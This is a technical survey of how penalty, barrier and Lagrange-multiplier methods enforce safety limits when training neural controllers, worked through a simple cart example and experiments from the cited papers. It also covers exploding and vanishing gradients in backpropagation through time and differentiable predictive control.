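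According to Burke, a finite weight is enough at a local solution of a general problem if and only if the problem is "calm" there. The problem is calm if relaxing the constraint by a small amount u lowers the best cost near the solution by at most some fixed multiple of u, and that multiple is a sufficient weight. Moving the cart's limit from 0.8 to 0.8 + u lowers the best cost from 0.04 to (0.2 − u)², a reduction of 0.4u − u². This is never more than 0.4u, which is why the weight of 0.4 is enough.

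The same test shows why a squared hinge penalty is not exact. A squared hinge is a hinge applied to the squared violation. If a squared violation of u is allowed, the set point can go √u past the limit, which saves about 0.4√u. For small enough u, this saving is larger than any fixed multiple of u, so no finite weight makes the penalty exact. Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact penalty functions in nonlinear programming*, accordingly define their class of penalties to have a positive slope at zero violation.

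Calmness is hard to check directly, so theorems usually assume a condition that implies it, such as the well-known Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification. For inequality limits like these, it requires a single direction of parameter change that adds margin to every constraint currently at its limit. According to *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018), a sum of hinges is exact at any local optimum where this holds. For the sum to be exact for the whole problem, the qualification must hold at every global minimum, and for some weight the penalised loss must grow without bound as the parameters go to infinity.

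A neural controller trained with stochastic gradients doesn't meet all of these conditions. Its loss isn't convex, so only the local result applies. A safe optimum that is calm will be a local minimum of the penalised loss, but there may also be unsafe local minima, and descent can end in one of them. The growth condition fails for an ordinary ReLU network. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged, so the parameters can go to infinity while the loss stays the same.

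Averaging over starting states causes a less obvious failure. The earlier four-step rollout starts somewhere in [0, 0.5] and ends at (15θ + x(0))/16, so the largest θ that keeps every start within the limit for four steps is 0.82. If θ is slightly higher, only the starts closest to 0.5 violate the limit. Raising θ further deepens each violation and causes more starts to violate the limit, so the average violation is about 14 times the square of the excess over 0.82. A hinge averaged over a continuous initial set therefore behaves like a squared hinge. The excess is 0.012 at λ = 1 and 0.0013 at λ = 10, and no finite λ reduces it to zero.

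With a fixed list of N starting states, the hinge is exact again, but it may need a weight N times larger because averaging divides the penalty on the critical start by N. For this cart, the threshold is 0.384N if one of the N starts is at 0.5. Deshmukh and colleagues take the maximum over starting states instead, which keeps the threshold at 0.384 for any N.

### The kink and the vanishing slope

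Exactness is a property of the penalized loss's minimum, and training with a fixed step size may never settle there because the slope of a hinge jumps at the limit. On the cart with λ = 1, the gradient is about −0.4 just inside the limit and 0.6 just outside. With a step size of 0.1, an update from just inside moves the set point up by about 0.04, and one from just outside moves it down by about 0.06. The set point keeps moving between 0.74 and 0.84, so whether the final controller is safe depends on when training stops. Shrinking the step size over time reduces this movement.

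Burke wrote in 1991 that using penalties with a kink in algorithms was controversial because the kink can prevent fast convergence near the solution. Some researchers had designed smooth exact penalties to avoid this problem.

The squared hinge has no kink, but its slope shrinks as the violation does, so it pushes only weakly against the last part of the violation. Raising the weight λ strengthens that push but makes the already steep slope far from the limit even steeper. Beyond the limit, the cart's loss has a curvature of 2 + 2λ, so gradient descent there is stable only for step sizes below 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, the step size has to be below 0.01, and a violation of 0.002 still remains.

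Squared penalties are still common. *Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies* (Ip, Makrygiorgos and Mesbah, 2024) uses one to keep the state within limits while training a controller to bring a system to rest at a target. A neural ODE here is a differential equation that contains the controller network and is simulated in continuous time by a numerical solver. The paper's main loss penalizes the controller whenever the state's squared distance from the target shrinks more slowly than a chosen exponential rate. The paper adds β·max(0, g)² to this loss, where g is the amount by which the state exceeds its limit and is negative when the state is within the limit.

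The paper justifies the penalty with a convergence theorem that it says guarantees a feasible solution. For a squared penalty, that guarantee holds only in the limit as the weight β goes to infinity, but the paper fixes β at 5 in one problem and 50 in the other. It acknowledges a trade-off between the two terms. In the first problem, the controller had to move an object 1 m from rest within 1.5 seconds without exceeding 2.8 m/s. The controller trained with the speed penalty took longer to reach the target than the one trained without it.

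Ip and colleagues report constraint violations of 0% for their method and 95% for a neural ODE controller without the Lyapunov loss, tested on 100 slightly altered starting states. This is weak evidence about squared penalties, because the two methods also differ in their main loss. Even without any speed penalty, the Lyapunov loss produced a lower peak speed than the baseline, so it may account for much of the difference in violations.

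### Tightening the limit

A simple way to remove a small leftover violation is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. If the penalty on the cart starts at 0.8 − c instead of 0.8, the set point with the squared hinge is 0.8 + (0.2 − λc)/(1 + λ), which is safe as long as c is at least 0.2/λ. At λ = 9, a margin of 0.023 is enough to remove a violation that no finite weight could remove without a margin.

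Tightening the limit also helps with the hinge's kink. With λ = 1, a step size of 0.1 and c = 0.05, the set point moves around a limit of 0.75. The largest upward step from just inside that limit is 0.05, so once the set point is within the tightened limit, it never exceeds 0.8. A hinge on a tightened limit also has a nonzero slope between the two limits, so training starts correcting a trajectory while it is still safe. The target margin of 0.5 in Meng and Fan's loss does the same for robustness, and they found that it raised accuracy considerably.

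Adding a margin worsens performance. On the cart, a hinge with a margin of c raises the performance cost from 0.04 to (0.2 + c)², so c = 0.05 brings it to 0.0625, an increase of more than half. The size of the margin is also a guess for most systems, because the formula 0.2/λ requires the slope of the performance cost at the limit, which nobody knows in advance for a large network. One can measure the leftover violation on fresh rollouts and tighten the limit by slightly more, but a different controller may then have a different leftover violation.

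A large margin can also make a solvable task impossible. A robot with 0.04 m to spare on each side of a doorway can't pass through it with a margin of 0.05 m, so the penalty can never be zero.

### The case against penalties that stop at the limit

Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, argue against the hinge family because it has no gradient on the safe side. Suppose a network has to satisfy two constraints that pull in opposite directions and currently satisfies only one. The gradient comes entirely from the violated constraint, so nothing stops the next update from breaking the other, and training can alternate between the two violations. Kervadec and colleagues also object that penalties do not guarantee that the constraints hold, and that each penalty needs its own weight, found by trial and error.

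An ordinary logarithmic barrier has a gradient on the safe side, but it is undefined for an unsafe network, and a randomly initialised network is usually unsafe. Their alternative, the log-barrier extension, continues the barrier past the limit as a straight line. In terms of the margin d, it is

- −(1/t)·log d if d is at least 1/t²,
- −td + (1/t)·(1 + 2·log t) otherwise.

A single parameter t sets both pieces. The barrier's coefficient is 1/t, so raising t lowers it and closes the gap on the safe side. Raising t also makes the line steeper, since its slope is t, which avoids the problem the relaxed barrier had on the cart. Kervadec and colleagues raise t gradually during training, starting each stage from the network the previous stage produced.

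Kervadec and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the gap raises the unpenalised loss. For a convex problem with P constraints on each of N data points, a feasible solution that minimises the penalised loss has an unpenalised loss within PN/t of the constrained optimum. The cart is a convex problem with one constraint, so the bound is 1/t. At t = 238, the barrier's coefficient is 0.0042, the set point is 0.79 and the unpenalised loss is 0.0441. This is 0.0041 above the optimum, just within the bound of 0.0042. Kervadec and colleagues note that a neural network's problem isn't convex, so the bound does not apply there.

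Their experiments were on image segmentation, where a network marks the pixels that belong to an object. The score is the Dice index, which is 1 for a perfect overlap with the true region and 0 for none. One dataset had 1,000 training images, each with two circles of equal size, and the network had to mark the darker one. It was trained only with constraints on the size and centre of the marked region, without pixel labels. The log-barrier extension scored 0.945, compared with 0.998 for a network trained with full labels. The best competing method, which raises the weight of a constraint for as long as the network violates it, scored 0.798. A network trained with a squared hinge typically satisfied the size constraint but not the centre constraint, and marked parts of the wrong circle.

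On prostate scans with many competing constraints, the extension scored 0.813, while the squared hinge and the other methods scored zero. With a single size constraint, the extension scored 0.823 and the next best method scored 0.790. The smaller lead fits the paper's explanation, since a single constraint has little to compete with.

The evidence is indirect for controllers. In the first dataset, the constraints were the network's only source of information, whereas a controller also learns from its performance objective. Kervadec and colleagues also did not test a hinge on a tightened limit, which would have had a gradient before the original limit too. Still, a controller with many starting states and several obstacles faces competing constraints, because a change that clears an obstacle from one start can cause a collision from another.

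### Relaxed barriers in neural-ODE controllers

Sandoval and colleagues chose the relaxed barrier for similar reasons. An untrained controller may violate the state limits, so the penalty must be defined outside them, and a penalty that is zero everywhere inside the limits gives no correction near the boundary. Sandoval and colleagues apply the relaxed barrier only to the state. To keep the control input within its limits for any choice of parameters, they end the network with a scaled sigmoid, whose output always stays in a fixed interval. Ip and colleagues do the same.

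The exponential piece outside the limit is very steep when δ is small. With δ = 0.01 and a coefficient of 0.0042, the slope at a violation of 0.1 is about 25,000. The straight line of the log-barrier extension has a slope of 238 for the same barrier coefficient. Sandoval and colleagues therefore start with a large δ and tighten it in rounds:

1. Train the controller to follow a reasonable reference input, so that it starts from sensible behaviour.
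2. Choose the coefficient and δ so that the penalty and the performance cost are in a reasonable ratio, and optimise.
3. Lower δ until the penalty is back at that ratio, and optimise again from the current controller.
4. If lowering δ makes the loss too steep to optimise, raise the coefficient in that round instead.
5. Stop when the loss no longer falls or after a set number of rounds.

Raising the coefficient is the opposite of what a classical barrier method does, and on the cart it would widen the gap. It apparently worsened results only slightly in their tests. Their first system was a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test problem, and the controller had two hidden layers of 16 units. One of the variables had to stay above −0.4. Training without this constraint gave an objective value of 2.87, where lower is better. Training that controller further with the relaxed barrier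 gave 2.953, about 3% more, and the trajectory ran along the limit for part of the way. Both values closely match results that Vassiliadis and colleagues published in 1994 for the same problem.

Matching a known optimum is good evidence that the tightening works as an optimisation method. But the training used one fixed starting state and a precise second-order optimiser instead of stochastic gradients. Sandoval and colleagues point out that the controller has an output for every state. They plot its behaviour away from the training trajectory, but training never applied the penalty there.

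### Staying safe throughout training

The barrier is undefined for unsafe trajectories, which is a drawback if the first controller is unsafe. If the first controller is safe, this could be an advantage, because every later controller might then be safe too. Jin, Mou and Pappas (2021), in *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming*, claim this advantage for their method, Safe PDP. They distinguish methods that satisfy the constraints once training has converged from methods that try to satisfy them at every stage, and they place Safe PDP in the second group. For each constraint, Safe PDP adds −ε·log(margin) to the loss, and it lowers ε to approach the constrained optimum.

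The paper's theorem shows that if ε is small enough, the penalised problem has a safe local minimiser, and every controller sufficiently close to it is also safe. The minimiser approaches the constrained optimum as ε goes to zero. The proof requires smooth functions, linearly independent gradients for the constraints that are at their limits, and second-order conditions at the optimum. It does not cover the path from a distant starting controller to the neighbourhood of the minimiser, so the theorem is narrower than the abstract's claim that all intermediate results strictly respect the constraints.

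On that path, safety depends on the barrier being infinitely high at the limit, but a gradient step of finite length can jump over it. This happens to the cart with τ = 0.0042 and a step size of 0.1. Starting from θ = 0.5, descent moves to 0.599, 0.677, 0.738 and 0.784, and the fifth update jumps past the limit to 0.801. The logarithm is undefined there and the formula for its slope has changed sign, so a program that continued would move the set point further out. The standard protection is a line search, which shortens any step that would leave the safe region.

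Jin and colleagues tested the method by training neural controllers for a two-link robot arm and a quadrotor over horizons of about 50 steps. They plotted the control inputs from every training iteration, and none exceeded the limits, whereas some did in training without constraints. Training converged well for ε of 0.01 or less. The plots concern limits on the control input, which is easier to keep in range than a state many steps later because the controller outputs it directly.

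The method also needs to start from a safe controller. Jin and colleagues suggest training one to imitate safe demonstrations, which need not be optimal. For a system that nobody can yet control safely, producing those demonstrations would require solving the same problem first.

Safety during training matters more on real hardware than in a simulator. One unsafe intermediate controller can destroy a real quadrotor. A simulated crash does no damage, so training can use a penalty that is finite outside the limit, which lets it start from any controller, even an unsafe one.

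## Setting the weight on safety

The penalty weight λ sets how much extra performance cost training will accept to remove one unit of violation, so the weight needed depends on the units of both quantities. If the cart's positions are in metres, its performance cost is in square metres and its violation is in metres, and the hinge penalty needs a weight of 0.4 to hold the limit. In centimetres, the same problem needs a weight of 40. With the weight still at 0.4, the cart would stop at 99.8 cm, almost 20 cm past the limit. Summing the performance cost over a longer rollout or adding a term for control effort also changes the trade-off, so a weight that worked on one system is a poor guide to the weight another system needs.

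In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of weight matters. They trained neural controllers for four simulated robot-navigation tasks at a wide range of fixed weights, with ten training runs per setting. The best weight differed from task to task. Lower weights left the safety cost over its limit, while higher ones reduced the return, so only a narrow range gave good results.

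### Raising the weight in stages

The simplest way to find a weight λ is to train a controller, measure its violations on fresh rollouts, adjust λ and train again. Each trial is a full training run, which can take hours.

A schedule searches for λ within one training run. Training starts with a small λ so that the controller first learns the task. It then raises λ in stages, continuing from the current controller each time, and stops when the violation is small enough.

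Large weights make the loss hard to minimise. Suppose the cart's controller has a second parameter φ, with a cost of (φ − 1)² and no effect on safety. On its own, φ would reach its best value in one update with a step size of 0.5. With a squared hinge at λ = 99, the step size has to stay below 0.01 to keep θ stable, so halving the error in φ takes at least 34 updates. At λ = 9,999 it takes about 3,500. Such a problem is called ill-conditioned, because the same step size has to work for directions with very different curvatures.

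A hinge penalty adds no curvature, but the jump in its slope at the limit grows with λ. With λ = 10 and a step size of 0.1, a single update taken just past the limit moves the cart's set point from 0.8 to −0.16, which is behind every starting position.

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tested very large penalties on a simulated double pendulum. Their method applies a fixed penalty at every step after the controller has used up a safety allowance. Raising this penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually unsafe trajectories, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced additional outliers. They attribute these outliers to numerical problems, since the ordinary task cost per step was between 0 and 1, and note that the differences were small.

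### A multiplier that follows the violation

Training can also find the weight itself. Let g(θ) be the signed amount by which the controller exceeds the limit, which for the cart is θ − 0.8 and is negative when the cart is safe. The Lagrangian is

L(θ, ν) = J(θ) + ν · g(θ), with ν ≥ 0.

If θ is unsafe, g is positive and L grows without bound as ν increases. If θ is safe, the largest value L can take over all ν is J, which it reaches when ν · g is zero. Choosing θ to minimise the largest value of L over ν is therefore the same as minimising J over the safe controllers.

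To look for this point, training alternates between two updates. It lowers L over θ with the multiplier ν held fixed, and then moves ν uphill. The slope of L with respect to ν is g, so the second update is

ν ← max(0, ν + η · g(θ)),

where η is the multiplier's step size. The multiplier rises while the controller violates the limit and falls when there is margin to spare. Setting η to zero gives back a fixed weight.

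On the cart, the minimum over θ for a given ν is at θ = 1 − ν/2. With η = 1 and an exact minimisation before each update, the sequence is:

| Updates of ν so far | Multiplier ν | Set point θ | Distance past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.825 | 0.025 |
| In the limit | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The multiplier converges to 0.4, the slope of the performance cost at the limit, and nobody needs to know that slope in advance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. The set point approaches 0.8 from the unsafe side, so if training stops early, the cart is still over the limit.

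The step size η also affects whether the set point settles, because each update scales the multiplier's error by 1 − η/2. With η = 3, the set point overshoots and then gradually settles, moving from 1 to 0.7, 0.85 and 0.775. With η = 4, it alternates between 1 and 0.6 forever.

In practice, training takes only one or a few gradient steps on the network between multiplier updates, which makes overshooting more likely. The multiplier keeps growing while the controller is unsafe, and is too high by the time the controller becomes safe. The controller is then overcautious until the multiplier comes down, and the cycle can repeat. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which shows that the two updates together behave like an oscillator. The curvature of the Lagrangian in θ damps the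 oscillations. The cart's Lagrangian curves upwards, so its oscillations die out, but they would persist if the performance cost were linear.

Stooke and colleagues add damping by borrowing the PID controller from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier depends only on the sum of past violations. Theirs adds a term proportional to the current violation and another for how fast the violation is growing, so it reacts before a large sum has built up and drops quickly once the violation is gone.

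### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. While the limit is active, the loss is

J(θ) + ν · g(θ) + (μ/2) · g(θ)²,

where μ is a penalty factor. At the minimum of this loss, the combined weight pushing against the performance cost is ν + μ·g. The method makes this the new multiplier, ν ← max(0, ν + μ·g), so the multiplier takes over the work that the squared term was doing.

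With μ = 18 on the cart, the squared term is the same as a squared hinge with λ = 9, so the first round ends at the same θ = 0.82. The multiplier then rises to 0.36, and the second round ends at 0.802. The squared hinge alone needed a weight of 99 to reach that value. The third round ends at 0.8002. The violation shrinks tenfold each round, and the conditioning gets no worse because μ stays the same.

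The squared term also helps the multiplier converge, because it responds to a violation at once and adds curvature, which damps the oscillations. With exact minimisation, the cart's multiplier converges for every positive μ, whereas without the squared term it fails to converge once η reaches 4.

### The argument for constraints over fixed penalties

In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed weight is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They criticize losses that add the signed constraint function itself, λ·g, but exempt classical penalties, such as the hinge, that apply only to violations. On the cart, the signed version puts the set point at 0.8 only if λ is exactly 0.4, while the hinge does so at any weight of 0.4 or more.

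They start from the claim that, when a problem is not convex, there may be no weight at which the penalised loss has the right minimum. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x at most 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, about 0.524. The penalised loss, cos x + λ·sin x, is an arch, so its minimum is always at one of its ends, where its value is 1 (at x = 0) or λ (at x = π/2). Any λ below 1 therefore leads to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any λ above 1 leads to 0, where cos x is largest, so no weight gives π/6.

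A hinge penalty does better on this example. The global minimum of cos x + λ·max(0, sin x − 0.5) is at π/6 for every λ above about 1.73. However, π/2 remains a local minimum at any finite weight. With λ = 2, gradient descent from any x above about 1.11 still ends there.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that weights are laborious to tune, because a weight sets a trade-off and the resulting level of compliance is known only after training. They trained a small digit classifier that had to switch off at least half of its connections. They needed seven runs to find a weight that left 50.5% of the connections active, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, which gives little support to their claim that overshooting the target hurts performance.

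In a separate experiment, they trained a linear classifier on 400 points in the plane, half in each class, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. This requirement conflicts with accuracy because only half of the points belong to that class. They tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as multiplier step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes gave an average probability of 70%, with an accuracy of 84%. None of the fixed weights did, and the closest gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%.

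The ten-point gap in accuracy is partly due to the coarse grid. A weight of 1 was too low and the next value, 2.15, was too high, while the multiplier settled at 1.83. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight. Their claim that the step size was much easier to choose is better supported.

The multiplier added 5.2% to the training time of the linear classifier and 1.6% to that of the digit classifier. Both increases are about the same size as the variation between repeated runs.

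Their remaining objection is about accountability. A constraint sets a level that anyone can check, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. A language model that must never give unsafe responses might then give a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having said that this trade was being made. The objection is weaker for a hinge penalty, because its formula includes the limit.

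None of these experiments involved a controller.

### Why the plain multiplier fails on the same example

Gradient descent on x combined with gradient ascent on the multiplier also fails on the cosine problem. The Lagrangian is concave in x for every value of the multiplier, so descent moves x away from the solution even when the multiplier is correct. In the oscillator picture, the damping is negative. Ramirez and colleagues report that x either circles the solution or gets stuck at one end of the interval.

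They therefore update the multiplier with the PI controller from *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024). The multiplier is the running sum of violations plus κ times the current violation. In the descent step on x, the κ term has the same effect as adding (κ/2)·g², the squared term of the augmented Lagrangian, to the loss. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method are equivalent.

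With a limit of 0.5, the Lagrangian's curvature at the solution is about −1.15, and the extra term adds 0.75κ. When κ exceeds about 1.54, the total curvature is positive, so the solution is a local minimum that descent can converge to. Ramirez and colleagues set κ to 12 and recovered the solution at all eight limits they tried.

The remedy includes a coefficient set by hand. Like the weight of an exact hinge, it only has to exceed a threshold, and the multiplier sets the precise balance.

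### The case for keeping a fixed weight

A fixed weight needs no second set of updates and keeps the loss function the same throughout training. Kervadec and colleagues cite studies of image segmentation and human pose estimation in which simple squared penalties outperformed Lagrangian methods, even though theory favours Lagrangian methods. They identify the interaction between noisy network updates and multiplier updates as a source of instability. A multiplier can also stay positive for a while after the network has met the constraint, so training keeps applying pressure that is no longer needed.

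Kervadec and colleagues describe a variant by Nandwani and colleagues that avoids this push by applying the multiplier to a hinge. But a hinge is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall. Any increase caused by the untrained controller's violations therefore lasts for the rest of training.

Users often have to set a multiplier's initial value and learning rate by hand, and results are sensitive to both, according to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. Setting either too high may reduce the reward, and setting either too low may lead the controller to violate its constraints.

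The evidence on whether damping solves the problem is mixed. Sohrabi and colleagues report that their PI update reliably stabilises the multiplier and that its settings have predictable effects. They also report that momentum, a common way to smooth gradient steps, does not help. On robot navigation, Spoor and colleagues found that PID updates can reduce the oscillations but are very sensitive to their settings and did not consistently beat the ordinary update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the multiplier, which also estimates and cancels disturbances, but tests it only in simulation.

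Even so, the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, which did involve controllers, give some support to the multiplier. The ordinary multiplier update matched the best fixed weight on two of the four tasks and beat it on the other two, without a sweep over weights. Spoor and colleagues attribute the improvement to the changing weight, which makes training take a very different course.

A multiplier can also help detect a constraint that no controller can satisfy. In that case, the multiplier usually keeps growing, and Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning. With a fixed weight, training settles on a compromise, and the remaining violation could equally be due to a weight that is too low.

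### A limit on the average and a limit on every trajectory

Most of the reinforcement-learning work on multipliers uses a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a reward and a safety cost, and the controller has to

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total safety cost ≤ d,

where d is the budget. This is a weaker requirement than safety on every trajectory. With a budget of 25, the value that Spoor and colleagues used, a controller that costs nothing on nine trajectories out of ten and 250 on the tenth is acceptable. The multiplier does nothing about the tenth trajectory, because it responds only to the average, which is within budget.

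Sootla and colleagues showed that this also happens in a system without randomness. On their double pendulum, reducing the safety cost raises the task cost. Controllers trained with two standard methods that limit the average cost favoured the task from some starting states and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some trajectories were about as unsafe as those of a controller trained without a constraint.

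Their own method gives each trajectory its own budget. The controller's state includes the remaining budget, so it can act more carefully as the budget runs low, and the large fixed penalty applies once the budget is spent. Every test trajectory stayed within budget on a simpler pendulum task, but a few exceeded it on a harder navigation benchmark. Adding PID control to the multiplier made training steadier but left the final results about the same, because the limit still applied to the average across trajectories.

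If the safety cost is never negative, meeting an average budget of zero means a cost of zero on practically every trajectory. But the multiplier can then never fall, because the cost is never below budget. A single multiplier also applies the same weight everywhere. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), this usually produces a controller that is too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe near hazards.

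Zhang and colleagues set a separate limit for each starting state and train a second neural network to output that state's multiplier. Such networks oscillate even more than single multipliers, because raising the weight at a dangerous state also raises it at safe states nearby. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian and fit the network to the updated multiplier values, max(0, ν + μ·g), by ordinary regression. The penalty factor μ grows by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

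On eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each, this method gave the best overall balance of return and safety, and training was visibly steadier than with an ordinary multiplier network. The convergence proof assumes that the return is concave and the safety cost convex in the policy, which is not generally true of neural controllers.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the limit on the safety cost from zero to 0.1 to avoid overcautious controllers. This cost counts unsafe steps, with each step into the future counting 1% less than the one before. A single unsafe step 230 or more steps ahead adds less than 0.1, so a controller can meet the limit from a starting state that leads to a violation.

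## How the penalty's gradient reaches the controller

A penalty changes the controller only through its gradient with respect to the network's parameters. A violation at step 50 depends on every earlier control input, and the same parameters produced all of those inputs. Backpropagation through time combines the effects of the parameters through all of these inputs by applying the chain rule from the end of the rollout back to its start.

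### The chain rule along a rollout

Suppose the loss contains a penalty on the state at step T. The closed-loop Jacobian

A(t) = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x)

is the effect of a small change in x(t) on x(t+1). Its first term is the system's own response, and its second is the controller's reaction to the changed state. The parameters also act directly at each step, by changing the control input:

b(t) = (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂θ).

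With several state variables, both quantities are matrices. A parameter change moves x(t+1) by b(t), and each later step multiplies that movement by its own Jacobian. Adding up the contributions of all the steps gives

dx(T)/dθ = b(T−1) + A(T−1)·b(T−2) + A(T−1)·A(T−2)·b(T−3) + … + A(T−1)⋯A(1)·b(0).

The penalty's gradient is its slope at x(T) times this sum. If the loss penalises several steps, their gradients add up.

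Software computes the sum backwards. It runs the rollout, stores the states, and then starts from the penalty's slope with respect to x(T). Multiplying that slope by b(T−1) gives the last input's contribution, and multiplying it by A(T−1) gives the slope with respect to x(T−1). The software repeats both multiplications for each earlier step. One backward pass gives the gradient for every parameter in the network and takes an amount of computation comparable to the rollout, but the memory it needs grows with the horizon.

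On the cart, f(x, u) = x + u and u = 0.5(θ − x). The Jacobian is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and b is 0.5, so the sum is

0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.5^T = 1 − 0.5^T.

Differentiating the earlier formula x(T) = θ − (θ − x(0))/2^T gives the same answer. After five steps the derivative is about 0.97, of which the last input contributes 0.5 and the first only 0.03.

### Exploding and vanishing gradients

The first input's contribution to the gradient contains a product of T − 1 Jacobians. A factor of 1.1 per step grows to about 13,800 after 100 steps, and a factor of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.00003. Recurrent neural networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly to a sequence, have the same problem. *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2024) treats the closed loop as such a network, with one repeated unit for each time step.

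Gradients explode most easily early in training, when the controller has not yet stabilised the system. In one of Drgoňa and colleagues' test systems, a state variable grows by a factor of 1.2 per step without control, which compounds to a factor of about 6 over 10 steps and 83 million over 100. With a step size of 0.001, even a gradient of 13,800 would move a parameter by 13.8 in one update.

Vanishing gradients do no harm in the cart example, because the cart's early inputs have almost no effect on its later position and its recent inputs are enough to correct the set point. They matter when a late violation depends on an early choice. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left and hits a wall 80 steps later. If feedback returns the robot to the same path after any small change in the early turn, the gradient for that turn is close to zero, even though passing on the right would have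 avoided the wall.

Kogkalidis found that the gradient can also vanish inside the temporal formula, before it reaches the trajectory. Hashemi and colleagues evaluate the formula with a network whose depth grows only logarithmically with the formula's complexity.

### Ways to keep the gradient usable

The simplest remedy is a shorter rollout, but training then ignores any violation after the rollout ends. A compromise is to simulate the whole horizon but carry each penalty's gradient back only k steps. For the cart, the truncated gradient is 1 − 0.5^k, which already reaches 0.875 at k = 3. However, a penalty cannot correct inputs more than k steps before the violation, so this method cannot fix the robot's early turn.

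Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, which prevents enormous updates but cannot restore a gradient that has vanished. It can also leave the update pointing in the wrong direction. Suppose one unstable rollout in a batch of 100 has a gradient of 13,800 and the other 99 have gradients of −1. The average is about 137, so after clipping to a length of 1 the update still follows the unstable rollout. Clipping each rollout's gradient before averaging prevents this, but a severe failure then has no more influence than a mild one.

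A curriculum starts with short rollouts and lengthens them as the controller improves. By the time the rollouts are long, the controller has usually stabilised the system, so the gradient is less likely to explode. However, the schedule needs tuning, and short rollouts can teach the controller to head straight for the goal even when that leads to a dead end. Later stages must then undo this behaviour.

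Hashemi and colleagues shorten the chain by differentiating through the controller only at time steps chosen at random in each training iteration. At the other steps, they replace the controller with the control input it produced in an earlier iteration. They call this controller dropout, after dropout, the standard technique of randomly switching off a network's units during training.

If the cart's stored inputs are treated as constants, the input at a frozen step no longer reacts to the position, so the Jacobian there is 1 instead of 0.5, and the step adds nothing to the sum. With m sampled steps, the derivative is 1 − 0.5^m regardless of which steps are sampled. Sampling 10 steps out of 100 gives 0.999, almost exactly the true value. The cart is an easy case because it stays where it is without control. In a system that diverges without feedback, nothing would damp the growth across the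 frozen steps, and the gradient could still explode.

Random sampling can also miss the critical time, the step that determines the exact robustness, so Hashemi and colleagues propose adding that step to the sample. When this makes training fail, they switch to a smoothed robustness that depends on the whole trajectory. They report that their method cut training from hours to minutes and handled tasks thousands of steps long. The method assumes a deterministic model of the system, and they run a statistical check after training.

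### Differentiable predictive control

Drgoňa and colleagues call their method differentiable predictive control (DPC). It combines backpropagation through time with the short horizons of model predictive control (MPC). Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample starting states. For each one, also sample the parameters of a task, such as the reference to follow and the size and position of an obstacle.
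2. Feed the state and the task parameters to the network, which outputs the control input.
3. Simulate N steps with a known linear model of the system.
4. Compute the loss described earlier, including the ReLU penalties on the state and input limits.
5. Backpropagate through the rollouts and update the network.

The task parameters are inputs to the network, so one trained network can handle new references and limits without retraining. Approximate MPC also trains a network to replace the online solver, but it needs a large set of solved examples to imitate, whereas DPC learns directly from the loss.

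The experiments date from January 2022 and were all simulations, with training horizons of 1 to 20 steps. Two of them compared how long the neural controller and an online solver took to compute a control input.

| Task | DPC, mean | MPC, mean | DPC, longest | MPC, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter with 12 state variables | 0.196 ms | 8.676 ms | 0.997 ms | 95.744 ms |
| Avoiding an obstacle of varying shape and position | 3.492 ms | 135.291 ms | 7.001 ms | 214.420 ms |

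The network was about 40 times faster on average in both tasks. Drgoňa and colleagues also compared it with explicit MPC, which computes the whole control law in advance and stores it as a table of linear rules. At a horizon of one step, the table took 0.15 ms and the network took 0.37 ms. At eight steps, the table needed nearly 10 seconds and 459 MB, while the network needed 1.92 ms and about 22 kB.

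DPC also trained faster than approximate MPC. With 5,000 samples from an aircraft model, DPC took 631 seconds and approximate MPC took 1,928 seconds, including the time to solve the examples. The DPC controller acted more cautiously, stayed further from the input limits and took slightly longer to settle. Drgoňa and colleagues attribute this to averaging the loss over many starting states but did not test that explanation.

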